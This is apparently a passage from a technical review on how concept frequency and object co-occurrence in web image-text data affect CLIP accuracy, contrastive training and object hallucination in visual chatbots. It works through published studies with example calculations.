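Averaging accuracy within frequency bins makes the trend look tighter than it is for single concepts. The four LAION-400M averages in the first table have a correlation of 0.98 with the logarithm of frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that single concepts scatter around the same line with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the logarithms of their counts have a standard deviation of 1. Frequency then accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy, and the correlation across single concepts is 0.23. Averaging 100 such concepts in each of four bins shrinks the scatter of each average to 2.5 points and raises the correlation to about 0.94. A near-perfect line through bin averages is therefore very weak evidence that frequency predicts accuracy well for a single concept. The correlation also depends on how the bins are chosen. In *GuessBench*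 (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o had to guess what players had built in the video game Minecraft, and its accuracy rose with how common the answer is in a large text corpus. The correlation was 0.852 with one way of binning the answers and 0.770 with the other.

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ranked ImageNet's 1,000 classes by frequency and by accuracy, without binning them, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was weaker for CLIP models than for ordinary classifiers trained on labelled images, and it weakened further as the training data grew. This is the main evidence against the claim that frequency determines performance. It also agrees with the first table, where the slope is lowest for the largest corpus.

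Retrieval results can also be analysed without bins. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, predicted success on each test item from the average frequency of the objects in it. They used the geometric mean, which one rare object pulls down sharply. If one object has 1,000,000 examples and another has 100, the average is 10,000. The relationship was significant for every model they tested and approximately linear, but it flattened for the best models, whose recall was already close to 100% and had little room to rise.

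### Rare, or just hard?

A correlation between frequency and accuracy does not show how much rarity lowers accuracy, because rare concepts on the web also tend to be harder. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that very common concepts are often easy. "Black" appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions, and the colour is visible in the picture and looks much the same on shoes and on a horse. "Before" is harder, since a scene before a game looks completely different from one before an exam. The rare concepts in Let It Wag! include many species and aircraft that closely resemble one another, and telling two sparrows apart would be hard with any amount of data. The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to Let It Wag! therefore reflects both rarity and fine distinctions, and the test has no equally similar but common classes for comparison.

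The classes in Parashar and colleagues' bird test are more comparable, because all 200 are bird species. The accuracy gap between its rare and common species is 29 points, larger than on ImageNet, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. The rare species might still have more look-alikes, which would make them harder to identify.

Another check is to keep the classes fixed and change the data. LAION-2B is about 5.6 times as large as LAION-400M. If accuracy rises about 6 points with each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency, it should rise roughly 4.6 points when every concept grows in proportion. Averaged over Parashar and colleagues' nine tests, the same type of model gained 2.9 points on the common classes and 5.9 on the rare ones, which is about the predicted size. But everything else in the corpus grew too, so we can't attribute the gain to the extra examples of each concept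 alone.

A model may do badly on a rare concept because it has not learned what the thing looks like or because it has not learned the word for it. A single frequency per concept cannot distinguish these two problems. Replacing class names with their most frequent synonyms raised accuracy on the flower test from 68.0% to 76.6%, with no new training, but added only 0.7 points on ImageNet. Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, measured the two problems separately in three archives of historical photographs. For each subject term, they computed how tightly its photos cluster in CLIP's image embeddings and how close the term's own embedding is to the centre of that cluster. The two measures were nearly uncorrelated. Retrieval was poor in every archive for terms whose photos clustered tightly but whose own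 embedding was far from the centre, and in two of the three archives it was worse than for terms that failed on both measures.

As of 2026, researchers broadly accept that accuracy rises with concept frequency on average, but they dispute how much of this trend is caused by rarity itself. The best way to find out is to change the frequencies and train again. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* by sampling more often from small groups of similar images and less often from large ones. With the same number of samples seen, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 46.5% on Let It Wag! and from 66.2% to 69.2% on ImageNet. Rare concepts gained far more than common ones, as one would expect if rarity itself causes much of the lower accuracy.

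## What contrastive training does with rare concepts

Uniform sampling draws every training pair with equal probability, so each batch has roughly the same skew as the corpus. The contrastive loss makes its comparisons within these batches, so it seldom separates one rare concept from another. However, it also favours common concepts less strongly than ordinary classifier training does.

### Rare concepts seldom meet

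Suppose the night snake and the wormsnake each appear in one training pair per million, or about 400 pairs in LAION-400M. The chance that a batch of 4,096 pairs contains a night snake is about 0.0041, so one appears about once in 244 batches. The chance that a batch contains both snakes is 0.0041 squared, or about once in 60,000 batches.

A run of 12.8 billion samples has about 3.1 million batches of this size. The night snake appears 12,800 times, but only about 50 times in the same batch as a wormsnake. If one pair in a hundred shows a dog, each batch has about 41 dogs, and the loss compares night snakes with dogs roughly half a million times. For the same number of samples, the number of times the two snakes appear together grows in proportion to batch size, reaching about 420 with 32,768 pairs per batch.

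How much these missing comparisons matter depends on the scaling factor t in the CLIP loss. Researchers usually discuss its inverse, the temperature. Sheludzko, Duka and colleagues (2026), in *MM-TS*, explain that at a low temperature only the closest wrong answers affect the loss, while at a high temperature the many easy ones count as well. Suppose a night snake photo has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.28 with a wormsnake caption and 0.10 with every other caption in a batch of 4,096:

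| Loss on the night snake photo | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| no wormsnake in the batch | 6.32 | 0.00001 |
| one wormsnake in the batch | 6.32 | 0.13 |

In CLIP, t can rise to at most 100. At that value, the photo produces almost no loss unless the wormsnake is present, so the encoders would learn little more about the photo from nearly all of its 12,800 appearances. When t is 10, the loss is large, but it comes from thousands of easy comparisons with dogs and shoes, so the wormsnake's presence makes no visible difference to it.

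Sheludzko and colleagues argue that rare concepts need a low temperature, which separates them from their neighbours, and that common concepts need a high temperature, which lets similar images form a group. They therefore cluster the captions before training and give pairs from larger clusters a higher temperature. In CC-3M, for example, a cluster of people working in offices has 69,669 pairs, while a cluster of cupcake sketches on blackboards has 2,904. Adjusting the temperature changes how strongly the loss separates the pairs in a batch, but it can't separate two snakes that never appear in the same batch.

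Rarity may also slow learning directly. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, analysed a small network with one attention layer, whose inputs mix common features, rare features and noise. Neurons first grow towards each feature at a rate set by its frequency, and some then specialise in a single feature. After training, a neuron's response to a feature is proportional to that feature's frequency relative to the most common one, so a feature a tenth as frequent ends up about a tenth as strong. A wider gap in frequency also leaves fewer specialised neurons. The analysis uses one encoder for both members of a pair, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a large model with separate image and text encoders.

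### Comparing CLIP with an ordinary classifier

Frequency predicts accuracy less well for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers, even though all this suggests it should matter a great deal to CLIP. Ordinary classifiers learn to give each image one label from a fixed list. To find out why the two differ, Wen and colleagues compared both kinds of training on the same images, which needed both captions and labels. ImageNet-Captions has about 449,000 ImageNet photos from Flickr, with their original titles, descriptions and tags. LAIONet has 3.26 million pairs from LAION-400M whose captions match an ImageNet class, and its class sizes are far more uneven.

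The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset in both ways. They then correlated class frequency with accuracy and with the number of test images the model assigned to each class. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. ImageNet tests every class equally often, so a high correlation in the last two columns means that the model predicts common classes too often.

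| Training data | Accuracy, classifier | Accuracy, CLIP | Predictions, classifier | Predictions, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| LAIONet | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| YFCC-15M | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

CLIP's predictions are almost unrelated to class frequency in two of the three datasets, while the classifier's follow it closely. The two differ less in accuracy, and only modestly on LAIONet. The comparison in the YFCC-15M row is less even, because a classifier can learn only from the about 2.9 million pairs whose captions name an ImageNet class.

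Wen and colleagues also trained the two models differently, using the AdamW optimiser in batches of 1,024 for CLIP and stochastic gradient descent in batches of 256 for the classifier. They point to other work in which Adam, a close relative of AdamW, did better than gradient descent on long-tailed data, so part of the gap could come from the optimiser.

### A different set of classes in every batch

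Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the set of possible answers. A classifier trained on ImageNet labels chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step. A CLIP batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 classes, and a batch from the web contains a far smaller share of the concepts in its corpus, so the classification problem changes with each batch.

Contrastive training protects rare classes by keeping the ratio of right to wrong answers the same for every caption. In a classifier, each training image raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of all the others. With a million labelled images that include one wormsnake and 10,000 dogs, "wormsnake" is the right answer once and a wrong answer 999,999 times, while "dog" is a wrong answer only 99 times for every time it is right. The classifier learns to give "wormsnake" a low score by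 default, which is sensible if future images have the same mix but lowers accuracy on a test with equally many images per class. In a CLIP batch of 4,096, every caption is the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for the other 4,095, whether it names a wormsnake or a dog.

Rawat, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Sampling and Labeling Bias for Learning in Large-Output Spaces*, worked out the general case. Let f be the score that a model gives a label, y the true label and y′ any other label. The usual classifier loss is

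$$\log\Big[1+\sum_{y'\neq y} e^{f_{y'}-f_y}\Big]$$

If the wrong answers are instead the labels of the other examples in the batch, with their contributions averaged, training in effect minimises

$$\log\Big[1+\sum_{y'\neq y}\pi_{y'}\,e^{f_{y'}-f_y}\Big]$$

where π is the frequency of a label in the training data. As a wrong answer, a label with one example per million counts 10,000 times less than a label with one per hundred, so training pushes its score down much less. Other researchers had already proposed this loss to help rare classes. Training with in-batch comparisons applies the same correction as a side effect.

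The second formula is an upper bound on the average loss, though Rawat and colleagues prove that it becomes accurate as the number of wrong answers grows. It also treats each label as a separate item with its own score, but CLIP embeds all captions with one text encoder, so training on one snake caption also moves the embeddings of other captions.

Wen and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the list of classes available to an ordinary classifier at each step. The list contained the classes of the images in the batch and, if it was too short, others drawn at random, with common classes more likely to be drawn. Smaller lists made the predictions less dependent on class frequency, until the classifier was about as robust as CLIP trained on simple captions. Lists of intermediate size also raised accuracy, with the best results at around 100 of the 1,000 classes. This is stronger evidence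 than the comparison with CLIP, because only the list of classes changed and the optimiser stayed the same. Drawing the extra classes with equal probability worked slightly less well, as one might expect from the formula of Rawat and colleagues, in which rare labels gain only if they seldom serve as wrong answers.

The same technique helped DINO, which learns from images alone by sorting them into 65,536 learned groups. When Wen and colleagues trained DINO on LAIONet, it did notably worse than DINO trained on ImageNet in 11 of 12 tests. Using a random 16,384 of the groups at each step closed most of the gap.

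### Captions, scale and the text encoder

The changing set of classes explains only part of CLIP's advantage. Wen and colleagues also trained CLIP on ImageNet-Captions with captions of varying detail. Template captions, such as "a photo of a payphone", carry no more information than the label. With these, CLIP's predictions were still much less biased than the classifier's, which fits the explanation above. But its accuracy was lower overall and depended more on class frequency than when the captions combined titles, descriptions and tags. Real captions also describe what a photo of a payphone shares with other photos, such as being taken at night.

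The researchers also trained CLIP on random subsets of LAIONet, from one thirty-second of the pairs up to all of them. As the subsets grew, accuracy rose and became less correlated with class frequency. A random subset keeps the proportions of the full dataset, so the improvement came from more examples of everything, without any balancing.

Another experiment kept the dataset size at 450,000 pairs and varied the class mix. CLIP was more biased when trained on LAIONet pairs with their natural, very uneven mix than when trained on LAIONet pairs chosen to match the less skewed class frequencies of ImageNet-Captions. So the loss compensates for only part of the skew, and reducing the skew in the data still lowers bias.

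Starting with a good text encoder had a similar effect to adding data. Using a fixed text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP made the new model more accurate and less biased at the same data size. Letting the encoder change during training removed the benefit, and using a fixed RoBERTa, which had learned from text alone, made the results worse.

They then cut the rarest classes in ImageNet-Captions to a single image each, or to none. CLIP trained from scratch failed on these classes, so in-batch comparison does not make up for a lack of examples in a dataset this small. CLIP did much better with the fixed text encoder. A classifier that used the same text embeddings for its classes improved on very few of the rare ones until it also had a changing list of classes. The text encoder had already learned the names of the rare classes from OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, so these classes were not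 really new to the models that used it.

### The loss as a form of balancing

*The Benefits of Balance* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the CLIP loss is a kind of balancing. Balancing starts with a table of positive numbers and a target total for each row and column. It multiplies each row by the factor that gives it the right total, then does the same for the columns. Adjusting the columns changes the row totals slightly, so the process repeats. Statisticians have long used it to adjust survey tables to known population figures.

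For the CLIP loss, the table holds the exponentiated similarities in a batch, with images as rows and captions as columns. Dividing each row by its sum is a row step with the same target total for every image. For the beach dog, this turned the values 20.1, 12.2 and 1.6 into shares of 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05. Dividing each column by its sum is a column step. The CLIP loss applies each step once, both times to the original table, and averages the results.

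Choosing training data by keyword fits the same description. The table's rows are captions and its columns are keywords, so a column's total shows how common that keyword is. Keeping fewer captions that contain very common keywords is one column step towards a target with more even column totals.

Liu and colleagues' main theorem concerns variance, the amount by which an estimate varies from one random sample to the next. Suppose that half of all pairs show dogs and half show ocarinas, and that a model's loss is 1 on every dog and 3 on every ocarina. The true average is 2. A batch of three dogs and one ocarina gives 1.5 because it has too many dogs. If we reweight the batch so that each kind counts for half, the estimate is exactly 2. If the loss also varied among individual dogs, that variation would remain. Liu and colleagues prove that for large samples balancing removes the part of the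 variance that comes from the chance mix of rows and columns, and calculate how much each further step removes. A less noisy estimate of the loss should make each training step more reliable.

The theorem assumes that the target totals are the true ones, so it does not show that flattening a long tail helps rare concepts. If 99% of pairs really show dogs, the average loss in the example is 1.02, and reweighting to equal shares gives about 2. The reweighted average may be a better goal for someone who cares about ocarinas, but it is a different quantity, and the theorem does not show that optimizing it produces a better model. When Liu and colleagues simulated wrong targets, the worst ones roughly tripled the mean squared error of the balanced estimate.

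The guarantee is weak for very rare concepts even with the right targets. The required sample size grows as the inverse square of the smallest target frequency. For a concept that appears in one pair per million, the bound is a constant times a trillion pairs, far more than any image-text dataset contains.

Liu and colleagues ran small experiments, training small networks on top of fixed, pretrained encoders with 174,594 images from the 250 most common classes of ImageNet-Captions. Two balancing steps in the loss gave better zero-shot accuracy than the usual one, and one was better than none. Balancing the data by keyword reduced the frequency gap between the most and least common keywords from about five orders of magnitude to less than two, and accuracy improved moderately, mostly with small batches. Because the experiments left out the rare classes, they provide little evidence about rare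 concepts.

### Why the tail still lags

The findings of Wen and colleagues are compatible with those of studies that report a large tail deficit in the same models. CLIP has little tendency to answer "dog" just because dogs are common, but it remains less accurate on rare classes on average. In the talk slides *A study of CLIP on model robustness and data imbalance*, Wen (2024) still describes a weak correlation between frequency and accuracy. In-batch comparison removes most of the default preference for common names, but it gives a rare concept no extra examples and no extra comparisons with the concepts it resembles.

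If a lack of such comparisons is part of the problem, the remaining errors should be mostly confusions between similar things. Wen and colleagues found this in the larger models. In CLIP models trained on 12 to 15 million pairs, the classes with low accuracy lay close to most other classes in the embedding space. In models trained on 400 million pairs or more, the low-accuracy classes were close only to their nearest neighbours. The larger models were also fairly robust on most of the other tests, but did worse on birds, flowers and satellite images, the three tests on which Parashar and colleagues found the largest gaps between common and rare classes.

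CLIP reaches at least 50% accuracy on 12 of the 29 ImageNet classes that have fewer than ten matching captions in YFCC-15M. "Potter's wheel" and "curly-coated retriever" have one matching caption each, but CLIP's accuracy is 72% on the first and 6% on the second. The caption search may have missed examples of both, so the comparison is only suggestive. A possible explanation is that ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds but no other class much like a potter's wheel. A rare dog breed needs training batches that contain other dogs it could be mistaken for. Uniform sampling provides these only by chance, but methods that choose the concepts in each batch can include them deliberately.

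## Objects that usually appear together

A model trained on millions of examples of a concept can still fail to recognize it when it appears with unusual objects. Web photos mostly show dogs with people, leashes, sofas and grass, so a model trained on them can learn to use a sofa as evidence of a dog. This does no harm on most test photos, because they show dogs in the same settings. To find out how much it matters on other photos, researchers first need to measure how unusual a pair of concepts is.

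### Pointwise mutual information

A raw count of how often two concepts share a training pair is misleading, because two very common concepts will meet often by accident. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the number of meetings with the number that chance would produce:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain concept a, p(b) is the share that contain b, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both. If the concepts are independent, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means the concepts appear together more often than chance predicts, and a negative PMI means less often.

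Suppose a corpus has 400 million captions, of which 200,000 contain "toothbrush" and 100,000 contain "toothpaste". If the two words appeared independently, we would expect 200,000 × 100,000 / 400,000,000 = 50 captions to contain both.

| Pair | Shared captions by chance | Actual shared captions | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toothbrush, toothpaste | 50 | 20,000 | 400 | 6.0 |
| toothbrush, piano | 400 | 8 | 0.02 | −3.9 |

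Qu and Xie computed PMI for the captions of LAION-400M, and all the values they print are negative, even for words that obviously belong together. The reason is their normalisation. They divided word counts by the size of the vocabulary and pair counts by the number of possible word pairs, instead of dividing both by the number of captions. The vocabulary size then cancels almost exactly, which leaves

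$$\ln\frac{2\,n_{ab}}{n_a n_b}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\ln\frac{N\,n_{ab}}{n_a n_b}$$

where each n is a number of captions and N is the total. Every value is therefore too low by the same amount, the logarithm of N/2, which is about 19.1 for 400 million captions. Rankings and correlations stay the same, but independence now lies near −19.1 and not at zero. "Breakfast" and "banana" have a printed PMI of −17.9, which corresponds to 1.2, or about three times as many meetings as chance predicts. "Rifle" and "muffin" are at −23.0, which corresponds to −3.9, or about a fiftieth of the chance level. "Cable" and "speaker", one of the paper's examples of a high PMI, come out at −19.1, so they are roughly independent. The conversion is approximate because Qu and Xie also added constants to the counts, so that pairs with no meetings have a PMI at all.

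PMI from captions also measures association between words rather than between objects. Qu and Xie list "chart" and "pot pie" as a pair with a very high PMI. They matched ImageNet classes by the last word of the name, so "pot pie" was matched as "pie", and the high value almost certainly comes from pie charts.

### Unusual pairs in generated images

To test CLIP on pairs across the whole PMI range, Qu and Xie needed images of combinations that photographs rarely show. They chose 200,000 word pairs, including some that never appear together in LAION-400M. In each pair, one word names an ImageNet class and the other names something a picture can show. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote a one-sentence caption focused on both things, and the image generator Flux.1-dev drew the scene, such as a blueberry muffin on the stock of a rifle. On the resulting test set, GenPairs, CLIP does ordinary zero-shot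 classification, with the ImageNet class as the correct answer.

A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M scored 14 points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest, and its accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with PMI. Averaging PMI over all the word pairs in the caption raised the correlation to 0.99 and the gap to 18 points, so the rest of the scene matters too.

As with concept frequency, the correlation is this close to 1 because it averages over many images, so the 14-point gap is more useful. On the single-concept tests, LAION-400M models gained about 6 points for every tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. At that rate, a 14-point gain would take roughly 200 times as many examples. The two tests differ in many ways, so this gives only the order of magnitude, but the effect of which objects appear together is clearly not minor.

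Larger models hardly reduce the gap. It was 14.8 points for ViT-B/32 and 13.4 for EVA01-g/14, the largest of four models trained on the same data.

The image generator also learned from web data, so it may draw odd combinations badly. If the rifle under the muffin is malformed, CLIP's mistake is weak evidence about CLIP itself. Qu and Xie looked at the images and found them realistic even at low PMI, but they list this possible flaw as a limitation.

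### Pasting objects into photos

Their second test, ImageNet-Paste, adds generated objects to real ImageNet photos. They generated a picture of each extra object on a white background, cut the object out, shrank it to at most 10% of the size of the photo and pasted it at a random position. The main object is therefore real, whatever its PMI with the pasted one. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75, and accuracy differed by 10 points between the highest and lowest PMI.

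The researchers describe this as damage from unusual objects. But typical objects may also help, as a pasted leash would help a model recognize a dog, and the gap would then include both effects.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for ten epochs, pasting objects onto the training photos. On new pasted images, the gap shrank from 10 points to 1. But on GenPairs, the link between accuracy and PMI was almost the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photos. Qu and Xie suggest that the two sets test different aspects of the model. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to ignore small cut-outs with sharp edges, which doesn't help when the muffin and the rifle are both large and belong to the same scene.

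### Unedited photographs

Neither test shows what happens in real photos. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran the comparison on COCO, using its object labels. It used normalised PMI, which divides PMI by −ln p(a,b) and so always lies between −1 and 1. For the invented counts above, normalised PMI is 0.60 for toothbrush and toothpaste and −0.22 for toothbrush and piano. The division makes rare and common objects easier to compare.

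For each kind of object, they ranked the other objects by this measure. A test photo counted as typical if it contained an object from the top fifth of the ranking and none from the bottom fifth, and as atypical if it contained one from the bottom fifth and none from the top. That left 465 typical and 389 atypical photos. OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-B/16) scored 9.5 points lower on the atypical photos, and a model of the same size trained on LAION-2B scored 11.0 points lower. Object detectors and DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, scored 5.4 to 9.5 points lower, so the gap is not unique to contrastive training.

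The rankings of companion objects come from COCO, not from web captions. When Gairola and colleagues used statistics from Objects365, another labelled dataset, the gaps for the detectors and DINOv3 models they re-tested shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared. Some of the original gap therefore reflects quirks of COCO.

They also built a generated test set with up to five companions per scene, including objects that never meet in COCO's training photos. Here they could separate the effects of data and model size:

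| Change | Models | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| more training pairs, same size | CLIP (400 million) to OpenCLIP (2 billion) | 10.8 | 14.7 |
| larger model, same data | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14 | 16.5 | 11.0 |

Larger models narrowed the gap more here than on GenPairs, with little change after ViT-L/14. The row on data comes from a single comparison between two corpora that differ in more than size. But it is not very surprising that the gap widened with the larger corpus if larger web corpora mostly repeat the pairings in smaller ones.

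Gairola and colleagues also tested whether people have the same trouble with generated scenes, which Qu and Xie had not done. Volunteers correctly named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it was with objects it never appears with. The accuracy of a DINOv3 model fine-tuned in the standard way fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The volunteers saw only 100 scenes of each kind, from an early version of the test set, but a 31-point drop for the model and a 1-point drop for people is hard to explain by flaws in the generated images.

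### Visual chatbots

Because many visual chatbots rely on a CLIP encoder, the same weakness could reach their answers. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on an encoder that had itself learned from LAION-400M. They then took the PMI of every word pair in a question and its correct answer and averaged them. "Who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman" gives the words "wear", "glasses" and "woman". They did the same for the standard LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's CLIP:

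| Questions | LAION-400M encoder: gap (correlation) | OpenAI encoder: gap (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| about text in images (TextVQA) | 15 points (0.70) | 10 points (0.76) |
| open-ended (VQAv2) | 15 points (0.62) | 13 points (0.73) |
| yes/no (VQAv2) | 4 points (0.80) | not reported |

OpenAI's encoder never trained on LAION-400M, yet the LAION statistics predict its mistakes about as well. Unusual pairs, like rare concepts, are evidently much the same across web corpora. This also weakens the case that the encoder is the cause. Word pairs that are common in web captions are also common in other text, including the text LLaVA's language model learned from, so the correlation doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model is responsible. Replacing the encoder with larger ones reduced the gap by 0.7 to 1.8 points.

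On VQAv2 questions whose correct answer is "yes", LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in the question had a high PMI (a correlation of 0.77). Qu and Xie conclude that the model tends towards "yes" for familiar combinations whatever the image shows. Their measurement doesn't establish this, because it covers only questions for which "yes" is right, and a model that was just better at recognising familiar scenes would produce the same pattern. Showing a bias requires questions about things that are absent from the image.

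### Reporting objects that are not there

Object hallucination is when a model describes an object that the image doesn't contain. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) has the cleanest test of the role of co-occurrence. For each image, it ranks the missing objects by their total PMI with the objects present and picks the top one. For a set table without a fork, this would probably be the fork. The models did well when asked about objects that were present and about random absent ones, but their accuracy fell on absent objects that fitted the scene. A general habit of saying "yes" would also have lowered accuracy on the random absent objects.

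Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, took 500 photos from COCO's training set, which the chatbots had probably seen in training. They covered one object in each photo with a black patch and asked whether the object was in the image. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters correctly said "no" for 49.0% of the covered objects. Larger models did not always do better, as Alibaba's open Qwen2-VL models got 94.2% with 2 billion parameters and 64.2% with 72 billion. A model might say "yes" from memory of that particular photo or because such scenes usually contain the object, and the test does not distinguish the two. The black patch is also a hint, since it has the shape of the missing object.

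They also examined the model's expectations more directly, by looking at the scores it gives to possible next words while it writes a caption. For photos that showed a remote control, a bed and a person, "TV" and "laptop" got higher scores than the names of other absent objects.

Several other papers found a similar pattern. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) used photos with a dining table but no person, cup or bottle, and the model often reported the missing items. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) examined captions for 500 COCO photos and found that invented objects often come in familiar pairs and cluster around words that the model would have written almost regardless of the image. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced the images with noise. The models still answered more than 95% of ordinary questions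 correctly on average, but far fewer of the questions about scenes that defy common sense. A high score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image.

The studies disagree about where in the model the error arises. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states to detect whether an object was present. On the covered images, the classifiers were right about 95% of the time, compared with about 81% for the model's own answers. They concluded that the internal states contain the information but the last layer loses it when turning them into words. *NoLan* (2026) also found that LLaVA's CLIP encoder can detect whether objects are present in cases where LLaVA answers incorrectly, although its test asked about randomly chosen objects, which are easier. *When Language Overwrites Vision* instead attributes the error to image embeddings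 that are too strongly biased towards common text patterns, and found that removing the main directions of that bias cut the errors substantially.

These findings can be partly reconciled because the studies look at opposite errors. In GenPairs, CLIP misses an object that is there, and no language model is involved. In the hallucination tests, a chatbot reports an object that is not there, and the evidence suggests that the cause is mostly on the language side. Rebalancing image-text pairs for the encoder may therefore do more to reduce missed objects than falsely reported ones.

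### Combinations that never occurred in training

Wiedemer and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about CLIP. For each training corpus, they selected the COCO and Flickr-1K retrieval test items whose objects had all occurred in training, but never all in the same image-text pair. They used the matched counts of Udandarao and colleagues to determine which objects each training pair contained. These new combinations made up 17% to 44% of the test items when the model searched for an image, and 89% to 98% when it searched for a caption. The second range is higher because photos contain many background objects that captions rarely mention.

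Recall@10 on the new combinations was close to recall on the known ones when searching for images, and somewhat lower when searching for captions. The geometric mean of the single-object frequencies also predicted success on the new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues justify this mean with a simple search engine that first finds the photos with one object and then filters them for the other. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of finding the right photo is the product of their chances of success, so improving a strong step cannot make up for a weak one.

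Take a caption about a dog and an ocarina, with 2,000,000 training pairs for "dog" and 500 for "ocarina". The geometric mean is

$$\sqrt{2{,}000{,}000\times 500}\approx 31{,}600$$

If a caption mentions a dog and an ocarina, and the dataset has 2,000,000 dog pairs and 500 ocarina pairs, the square root of the product of these counts is about 31,600. This measures how familiar the caption's objects are. Adding 4,500 ocarina pairs raises it to 100,000, while adding 4,500 dog pairs raises it only to about 31,700. Reaching 100,000 with dogs alone would take 18 million more dog pairs. This is the basis for the researchers' advice to balance how often objects occur. However, mentioning another common object can also raise the measure. If the caption also mentions a table, and "table" has 1,000,000 pairs, the cube root of the three-way product is 100,000. That is about three times the original value,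 though the ocarina is as rare as before.

An item counts as new if no training pair contained all of its objects, so a photo of a dog, a table, a cup and a chair can be new even if every two of them have appeared together thousands of times. A matched count includes only objects that are in both the image and the caption, so a training photo of a dog and an ocarina is not counted as an instance of the two together if its caption names only the dog. Some of the new combinations were therefore probably in the training images.

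### Why the results look so different

One study found that CLIP handles unseen combinations almost as well as seen ones, while another found that its score drops 14 points on unusual combinations. Much of the difference comes from what each study measured.

A co-occurrence count of zero indicates a low PMI only when chance would predict many co-occurrences. Two objects that each appear in 10,000 of 400 million image-text pairs would appear together 0.25 times by chance, so a count of zero is unremarkable. If each appeared in a million, chance would predict 2,500 co-occurrences, and a count of zero would need another explanation. The lowest PMI values in GenPairs come from common words like these, while the new combinations of Wiedemer and colleagues can include many pairs of rare objects. Their measure also has no term for object pairs, so it can show that single-object frequency matters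 but would miss an additional effect of PMI among the unseen combinations.

The tasks also differ, and an unusual combination can even help in retrieval. If only one photo in the collection shows a dog with an ocarina, a model that recognises the ocarina, or anything else unusual in the caption, has a good chance of ranking that photo in the top ten. In classification, the model must choose one of 1,000 labels, and the second object competes with the right answer. For example, CLIP classified a GenPairs image of a nautilus shell on a corral fence as a night snake.

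The images also differ. Every COCO photo shows a real scene, whereas GenPairs includes unlikely combinations such as muffins on rifles. This difference cannot be the main explanation, however, because CLIP also lost about 10 points on the atypical COCO photos.

The findings conflict on one point, which is whether CLIP learns to understand each object class independently. Wiedemer and colleagues write that it does. Qu and Xie, and Gairola and colleagues, find that CLIP's accuracy on an object depends on what appears next to it, so the claim can't be strictly true. Their results are still compatible with the weaker claim that CLIP can often handle an unseen combination if it has learned the parts well. A decisive experiment would score the same unseen pairs on both tasks, varying PMI and single-object frequency separately.

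### Covering more combinations

If the proportions of web data are the problem, the remedy might be more varied data rather than more data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* using small, fully controlled datasets, such as coloured digits, simple shapes and rendered animals. They picked two properties, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values, which gives n × n combinations. They trained a network from scratch on only k combinations for each value, then tested how well it identified both properties in images of the combinations left out.

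With three values and two combinations for each, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had seen, but their accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78 points on the others. The researchers then reduced the setting to one combination per value and quadrupled the number of images, and the networks still lost 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. If every red object is a square and every square is red, a network can identify both colour and shape from the colour alone, and showing it more red squares will not correct this. Web data rarely has such strict pairings, but the experiment isolates a real mechanism and shows that adding combinations worked better than adding images.

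The share of the grid seen in training made the difference:

| Share of combinations seen | What the networks learned |
|---|---|
| under 10% | misleading cues, with chance-level accuracy on unseen combinations |
| about 25% to 75% | each property on its own, with 60% to 80% accuracy on unseen combinations |
| over 75% | properties that combine freely, with over 90% accuracy on most datasets |

In the last case the embeddings were close to what the researchers call linearly factored, which means that the embedding of a combination is the sum of one part per property:

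$$u(\text{red square}) = u(\text{red}) + u(\text{square})$$

This structure makes unseen combinations predictable. The embedding of a red circle must equal that of a red square plus that of a blue circle minus that of a blue square, because the parts for blue and square cancel. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others correctly if the embeddings are perfectly factored and their parts are sufficiently independent.

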